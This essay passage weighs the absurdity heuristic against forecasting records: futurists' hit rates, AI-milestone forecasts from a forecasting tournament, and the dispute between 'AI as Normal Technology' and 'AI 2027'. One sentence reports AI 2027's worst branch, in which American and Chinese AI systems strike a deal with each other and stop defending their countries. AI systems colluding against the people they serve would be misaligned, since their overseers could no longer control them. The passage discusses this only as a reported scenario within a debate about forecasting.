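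Two later reviews reached very different results. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky describes asking the company Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because the three writers thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Arb searched only their nonfiction, covering 475 files, or about a third of it. In *futurist predictions*, Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

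| Forecaster | Share judged correct | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | About 50% | Arb Research |
| Arthur C. Clarke | About 50% | Arb Research |
| Robert Heinlein | About 35% | Arb Research |
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Luu |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Luu |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Luu |

A sceptic who gave every prediction a 1% chance would have done much worse than the agnostic on Asimov's predictions, but better on those of each of Luu's three futurists.

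Scores also depend heavily on the scorer. An admirer of Kurzweil credited him with 86% on a list of 147 predictions, while Luu scored the same list at 7%. Some correct predictions are worth little. One of Heinlein's was that nobody would invent time travel, which is itself a dismissal of an absurd idea.

Each of these percentages covers everything a person predicted, so none of them measures how often strange-sounding predictions come true. Strange predictions probably come true less often than the rest. If so, the share for Asimov's stranger predictions is lower than his overall 50%, and it could be above or below 15%.

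The track record also depends on what counts as a success. In an earlier short post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technologically feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect things too soon. A commenter who had read a history of failed predictions said that too much optimism was the more common error. Both could be right. "That will never happen" and "that won't happen by 2000" may be reactions to the same odd idea, but the second is a much safer prediction.

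### Wrong dismissals and right ones

Lee de Forest's promise that radio would soon carry speech across the Atlantic was wrongly dismissed. He was prosecuted over it in 1913, but in 1915 engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

The accusation made claims about both radio and a company. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted some of his colleagues, so investors who stayed away because the promise sounded ridiculous may have been right not to invest, even though they were wrong about the technology.

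The inventor Buckminster Fuller made a similar-sounding prediction that almost nobody remembers. He said it would become possible to send people by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. Anyone who dismissed this as absurd was right. Someone who knew some physics could have told the two predictions apart, though it would have been hard to do so from how they sounded. Radio already carried speech over shorter distances in 1913, whereas Fuller's only basis was that the word "frequency" applied to both things.

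Luu's review contains many more predictions that a sceptic could safely have dismissed. Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, which would let people go on living indefinitely. These failures don't appear in lists of foolish scepticism, because people rarely become famous for correctly doubting a prediction.

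Experts sometimes wrongly dismiss ideas. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market. He knew far more about the industry than most people who laughed at de Forest knew about radio. The iPhone wasn't a bizarre idea, so his mistake looks more like ordinary overconfidence than absurdity bias.

The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record of dismissals in Luu's review, and reports winning all 23 of his bets. He mostly waits for someone to make a strong, unrealistic claim and then bets against it. If 15% of the claims he bet against had been true, and the bets were independent, he would have had only a 2% chance of winning them all. So a sceptic who gives claims like these a 1% chance of being true would probably be more accurate than an agnostic who gives them 50%.

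Caplan chose his bets, though, so like the famous mistakes they are not a representative sample, and not all of them were about strange claims. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Luu adds that Caplan's method cannot predict a big change until it is already very likely.

### What became of The Line

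Alexander's mockery of Neom in 2022 now looks justified. The skyscraper he found absurd, The Line, was meant to run for 170 kilometres and eventually house as many people as New York. In June, Lrytas' *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, said work would stop for at least four years. In October, Hochwarth's *The Line wird immer kleiner* (2026) described the project as at a standstill. That month Reuters reported, in Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), that the Saudis were also giving up a $2.5 billion football stadium planned for Neom.

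The halted project could still resume, but it would now take a remarkable recovery to prove Alexander wrong. Even so, the outcome is only slight evidence for trusting the heuristic. If he had given the building a 1% chance, he would have assigned 1.98 times as much probability to its failure as someone who said 50%, and one mistake like the one about de Forest would cancel more than five such gains. We also can't tell from this case whether the feeling of absurdity contributed to the verdict, since anyone who had calmly considered the cost of such a building would have reached the same one.

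### AI milestones that forecasters thought unlikely

Forecasts about AI avoid several of the problems with older predictions, because forecasters have given exact probabilities for precise outcomes. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on the topics and others superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the results, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected:

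| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad is a contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians have hours to write proofs. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score without outside aids. On this question, the superforecasters did worse than the agnostic by a factor of 22, and the experts did worse than the agnostic by a factor of 6.

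A superforecaster could make up for that loss if five other events they gave a 2.3% chance didn't happen, which may well have been the case. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because the tournament had many questions about unlikely events that never happened. Giving low probabilities to dramatic events may therefore have been a good policy across the tournament, though it worked badly for AI. The four AI results are closer to one surprise than to four, since similar advances in language models produced all of them.

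*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same result in an earlier, smaller experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

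In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded his own probability that AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025 as under 8%, and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. So even Yudkowsky, who named absurdity bias, thought the milestone was unlikely, or at least wasn't prepared to commit to a high number. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should gain a factor of 2 in credibility if AI won gold and lose a factor of about 1.1 if it didn't. Some readers thought a factor of 2 was too much for a single question that neither man had studied closely.

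Forecasters have since raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer, which used a ten-level scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The general public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

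The survey also covered AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

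These forecasts may again be too cautious, at least in the short run. The survey asked for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the research group METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

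### Confident AI predictions that failed

People who took AI very seriously have also made bad forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars to exist by 2010 and to be everywhere by 2019. He also thought computers would disappear as separate objects by 2010, with displays built into people's glasses.

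The logarithmic score penalizes these mistakes as heavily as wrong dismissals. Someone who gives 99% to a prediction that fails loses a factor of 50 to the agnostic, as does someone who gives 1% to a prediction that comes true. Kurzweil didn't attach probabilities to most of his predictions, but he claimed that his method worked with "remarkable precision". If he had given 90% to each prediction on the list that Luu scored at 7%, he would have done far worse than the agnostic.

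Many of these predictions were right about what was possible but gave the wrong date, which fits Muehlhauser's impression of futurists. For example, a sceptic in 1958 would have been right to say that computers would take more than ten years to play champion chess, but wrong to say they never would.

Forecasters can also avoid being proved wrong by moving the date. Luu points out that Kurzweil has postponed his predicted date for unlimited life expectancy by more than a year per year. But a changed forecast isn't always an evasion, since people who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier. *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026* shows that several researchers behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, moved their dates for human-level AI later over 2025. In 2026 two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs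 earlier again.

We have no review of enthusiasts' AI forecasts as careful as the one of the tournament, so we can't say which side has been less accurate overall. In the tournament, experts gave higher probabilities for AI progress than superforecasters did, but the two groups had nearly identical scores across the questions in the experts' own fields.

### Did the low forecasts come from a sense of absurdity?

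None of these studies asked forecasters how strange the outcomes seemed to them, so we can't tell whether the absurdity heuristic caused any particular low forecast. There is some reason to doubt that it was the main cause, because forecasters also underestimated test scores, and an AI scoring 70% on a mathematics test doesn't sound any more bizarre than one scoring 40%. They may simply have expected progress to continue at an ordinary pace.

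Forecasters also expected too much from some technologies that sound strange. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 600,000. The real figure was about 10,000. If strangeness had lowered all their forecasts, they should have been less optimistic about these machines.

Most of the reasons that tournament teams gave for doubting the danger from AI seem to be based on knowledge. Sceptics cited earlier failed AI forecasts and experts who thought current methods would hit a limit. But people can invent reasons for a conclusion they reached intuitively, as some of the students who rejected valid arguments about cigarettes may have done.

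Christiano comes closest to admitting that he relied on a feeling. He called his olympiad forecast "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. But it was more than a first impression, because he had competed in the olympiad himself and changed his numbers considerably after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs. His intuition was that the hardest problems, especially ones that fit no standard pattern, are very hard for machines. That is a view about how AI works, and the gold medal did not refute it, because the systems that reached gold in 2025 solved five of the six problems and missed the hardest.

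The rise in forecasts between 2025 and 2026 is also hard to interpret, because in those nine months forecasters both became more used to powerful AI and saw more evidence of what it could do. The public presumably became more used to AI too, and its forecasts hardly changed, which suggests that familiarity alone had little effect. But the public may also have followed the evidence less closely.

A future tournament could separate these explanations by asking people to rate how strange each outcome sounds before they give it a probability. If strange-sounding outcomes then happened more often than people had forecast, and equally unlikely but ordinary-sounding outcomes did not, that would be good evidence of absurdity bias. The tournament would need many questions, because events with a 2% chance happen only one time in fifty on average.

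## Does familiarity explain the appeal of seeing AI as a normal technology?

People who expect AI to change the world slowly may be rejecting rapid change because it sounds strange, or they may be reasoning from how earlier technologies spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reason from earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. Readers already know both, so the comparison is easy to understand, and that ease may make it seem more true.

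### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal technology" too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can keep under control.

The prediction depends on separating inventing new AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products, getting people to use them and reorganising firms around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

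Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. Hospitals, for example, have to be careful with it. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. AI also learns more slowly outside games. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because it wasn't safe to let them practise that fast on real roads.

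Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against the idea of superintelligence. They think intelligence has no single scale that covers different species, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think we should compare it with people who use AI. Outside a few tasks like chess, they don't expect it to do much better than those people. Their two testable predictions are that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

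### The main replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes nearly all of this. Scott Alexander, who mocked Neom, co-wrote the group's scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting systems will be far more capable than any that Narayanan and Kapoor consider. It argues that the obstacles that slow down hospitals hardly apply to AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own research.

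The AI Futures Project also thinks that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can type a question into ChatGPT today. The Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures are old by now, but they suggest that the two sides disagree about the present as well as the future.

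The AI Futures Project argues that a machine could be so much more capable than people that the difficulty of defining superintelligence would stop mattering. It borrows a joke from a paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a person. Size is hard to define, since a long thin snake could count as larger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger. The group also sees no reason to think today's best teams have reached the limit of forecasting, and notes that someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit at professional pundits.

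Another part of the reply describes something close to the absurdity heuristic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases. "Base-raters" doubted the worst scenarios "even if they cannot exactly say why", because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. The AI Futures Project sees the base-raters' mistake in Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. The project admits that other alarms proved false, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Narayanan and Kapoor do say why they expect slow change.

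### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the researcher Nicholas Carlini and three of *AI 2027*'s authors. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which they define roughly as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it won't be normal at all.

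They disagree about whether that could happen so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory, because it would require a long period of trial and error in the real world. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within the decade. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

So a person who thinks AI looks like a normal technology in 2026 isn't yet disagreeing with *AI 2027*. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

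### The fluency hypothesis

Ease of processing could make the normal-technology view more appealing. People already have a picture of what electricity did, so the claim that AI will be like electricity is easy to think about, and they may take that ease as a sign that the claim is true. They have little to help them picture machines taking over AI research and improving themselves beyond human understanding.

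The main replies to Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) comes closest, attributing the popularity of their essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. That would be wishful thinking, which can favour even an idea that is hard to follow if it is comforting enough. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, praises the essay's title as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker but expects people to misinterpret it.

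The fluency experiments in earlier sections used trivia, headlines and invented brands rather than claims about AI, so the hypothesis rests on extrapolation. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) looked for experiments on a related question, how the framing of a complex problem affects what people believe about it. Herd, who studied cognitive biases before moving to AI alignment, found none close enough to give even a rough estimate.

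It would be hard to test whether familiarity explains the appeal, because the comparison with electricity is evidence as well as being familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to have their full effect. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to human history, a pattern that has held three times has a one in five chance of failing the next time. That is a reason to expect slow change, but it doesn't justify calling fast change absurd.

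Researchers would therefore need two comparisons that differ in familiarity but support the same conclusion. They could tell some people that AI will spread as electricity did, and others that it will spread like an obscure invention that took just as long, and give both groups the same amount of history. If people found the electricity version more convincing, familiarity would be the likely reason. Even this test would not show whether familiarity also influences what people compare AI to in the first place.

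Any effect of familiarity would probably be modest. Repeating an absurd claim a few times lowers the odds against it by a factor of about 1.3 to 2. If an easy comparison raised the odds of the normal-technology view by the same factor, someone who would otherwise have thought it 50% likely would think it 57% to 67% likely.

Some of the essay's reception doesn't fit the hypothesis. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. The release didn't make electricity any more familiar, so these readers were probably responding to what they saw as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think they misread that evidence, since the thesis predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities improve quickly.

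The guide also mentions people responsible for AI strategy in various industries, who had already been thinking along the same lines and found that the essay matched what they had seen at work. They know how long organisations take to change their habits, so they may well agree because of what they know. But Narayanan and Kapoor may hear mostly from people who like the essay.

People who find the idea of AI as a normal technology easy to accept may have misunderstood the thesis. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually learn to do much of what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Someone who takes the phrase to mean that nothing much will happen has accepted a familiar idea that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

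### Catastrophe is familiar too

The fluency hypothesis assumes that the alternatives to seeing AI as a normal technology are unfamiliar, but films have shown machines turning on people for decades, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984. Utopian hopes for AI also have old precedents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that some writers treat AGI less as a technology than as what the investor Marc Andreessen called "our Philosopher's Stone".

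Fiction may not make these ideas more believable, because audiences know it is made up. In the pooled experiments on repetition, when people had some sign that a statement was false, they later rated it less true than a new one. A film could make a machine rebellion easy to picture and still teach people to think of it as fiction. Even the joint statement describes some of the predictions in *AI 2027* as "sci-fi-sounding".

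*AI 2027* is easy to imagine because it tells a story with dates and named AI systems. In its worst branch, American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other instead of defending their countries. Carroll's students thought a candidate was more likely to win an election after imagining the victory, so a vivid scenario may benefit more from ease of processing than an essay about how technology spreads. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2025, called Narayanan and Kapoor's paper important but "much less hyped".

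Detail makes a story easier to picture but also less probable. A scenario with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of happening as told. The general forecast behind the scenario could still come true in many other ways.

How people divide up the problem can matter even more. Herd compares two estimates from 2022 of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and estimated the risk at about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed three things that must all go right to avoid one if AGI comes soon, and put the risk above 90%.

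Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's steps a 60% chance would get a 5% risk of catastrophe. Someone who gave each of Soares's conditions a 45% chance would get a 91% risk, although neither person has a strong opinion about any single step. The two lists are about equally easy to read, but in Carlsmith's, catastrophe happens only if every step occurs, while in Soares's, it happens unless every condition is met. Much of the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology is also about which outcome happens by default.

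### Do unfamiliar things seem more dangerous?

If unfamiliar technologies seem riskier, AI's strangeness could make people fear it more. Earlier studies had found that people think a technology is less risky when they are familiar with it, but this may be because they knew more about it. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, avoided this problem by asking students about things that didn't exist.

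In two of their studies, students rated how harmful ten food additives were, judging only by names such as "Magnalroxate", which is fairly easy to pronounce, and "Hnegripitrom", which isn't. In a third, students rated amusement park rides with easy names such as "Chunta" or hard ones such as "Tsiischili". Some rated how risky the rides were on a day when they already felt unwell, and others how adventurous they were. All ratings ran from 1 to 7:

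| What students rated | Easy names | Hard names |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from additives, first study (20 students) | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| Harm from additives, second study (15 students) | 3.68 | 4.76 |
| Risk from rides | 3.02 | 4.35 |
| Adventurousness of rides | 3.06 | 4.04 |

The students in the second study also thought that additives with hard-to-pronounce names were newer, and this accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm. The ride ratings help test a rival explanation, that people simply dislike names they can't pronounce. If so, rides with such names should have seemed less exciting as well as riskier, but students expected them to be more exciting.

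The original studies used small samples and few names. Bahník and Vranka (2015) repeatedly found that people rated harder-to-pronounce additives as more harmful when the additives had the original names, but found no clear effect of difficulty with new names. They got this result in a study where 572 people each rated ten names drawn from the ten originals and 50 new ones, and in another where 186 people each rated 15 names drawn from the originals and 40 new ones. They published the work in 2017 as *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*.

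Ten names are a small sample of all possible names, however many people are tested. The hard names that Song and Schwarz picked may have sounded harmful for some reason other than their difficulty. In the study with 186 people, hard names still seemed newer, even among the new names. So difficulty made a substance seem unfamiliar, but that wasn't enough to make it seem dangerous.

If difficulty does raise perceived risk in some cases, people could find AI more frightening because the technology is unfamiliar, but find arguments that it will cause a catastrophe less believable because those arguments are unfamiliar too. The same person might worry about AI and still think talk of extinction is absurd. Polls about worry therefore can't show whether people believe the arguments, and an experiment on the fluency hypothesis should ask about both worry and belief.

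### Comparing AI company staff with the public

One could try to measure the effect of familiarity by comparing people who work on AI with the general public. Suppose a survey found that 80% of an AI company's staff and 20% of the public expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery within a few years.

Familiarity could explain some of the gap, since people at an AI company talk about such discoveries all the time. But if we treat these invented percentages as probabilities, the staff's odds are 16 times the public's, while repetition multiplied odds by only 1.3 to 2 in the experiments. An effect of that size would raise the public's 20% to between 25% and 33%. Years at such a company might have a larger effect than a few repetitions in a laboratory, but nobody has measured it.

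The staff would also have better grounds for judging how fast AI is improving, because they watch models being developed and may use some that the public hasn't seen.

Self-selection could explain the whole gap. People who expect little from AI are probably less likely to apply for jobs at an AI company. If people who expect a Nobel-level discovery are 16 times as likely as others to work there, a public with 20% believers would produce a staff with 80% believers, even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Staff with strong expectations may also be more willing to answer such a survey, and employees have a financial interest in the company's success.

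A company could measure self-selection by asking new employees the same question in their first week and again a year later. If 80% already said yes in the first week, neither familiarity nor knowledge gained on the job could be the reason. A rise over the year would be harder to interpret, because new employees get used to the idea and learn about the technology at the same time.

Such a survey also wouldn't measure support for the normal-technology view. A person can expect AI to make a great discovery soon and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that society will take decades to make full use of AI.

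### Why the source of a view's appeal doesn't settle its truth

Suppose an experiment showed that people accept the normal-technology view only because it is easy to think about. They would then accept it equally often whether it was true or false, so its popularity would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not be evidence either way. But the view would be no less likely to be true, because the evidence from the history of electricity would be unchanged. Only people who had counted the view's popularity, or their own feeling that it sounds right, as evidence would need to lower their estimates. Similarly, if self-selection explains why staff at an AI company are optimistic, the number of optimists there is not evidence about what AI will discover, though they could still be right.

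Many people feel that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed this feeling as a cognitive bias, but in their guide they say they were wrong to. People got used to the internet gradually, as prices fell and more websites appeared, but new AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still think that adoption is slow, but they now think the feeling has a real cause.

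Every position can also be explained psychologically. Herd suggests that some people may want to look forward to a bright future, while others may be attached to seeing themselves as willing to face doom. In Herd's rough model, such biases build up as people choose, judge and remember evidence. A belief that deserves 50% confidence ends up at 69% for a fairly careful thinker and 86% for a typical one, though several of the model's inputs are guesses. Because the model works the same way whichever side a person favours, it gives everyone a reason to be less confident, but not to switch sides.

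### Evidence about the dispute itself

Early productivity data seem to favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Their essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That corresponds to a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are more than two years old, and even newer ones might not separate the two views, because *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. If such a figure had a 90% chance under one view and an 80% chance under the other, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1.

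Whether AI is speeding up its own development is a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually. In the joint statement, both sides agree that automating part of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts would hold it back. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration once AI does all of the research. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, although they doubt this would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

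Forecasting contests between people and AI systems can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical questions. A tie wouldn't refute the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead for AI on such questions would.
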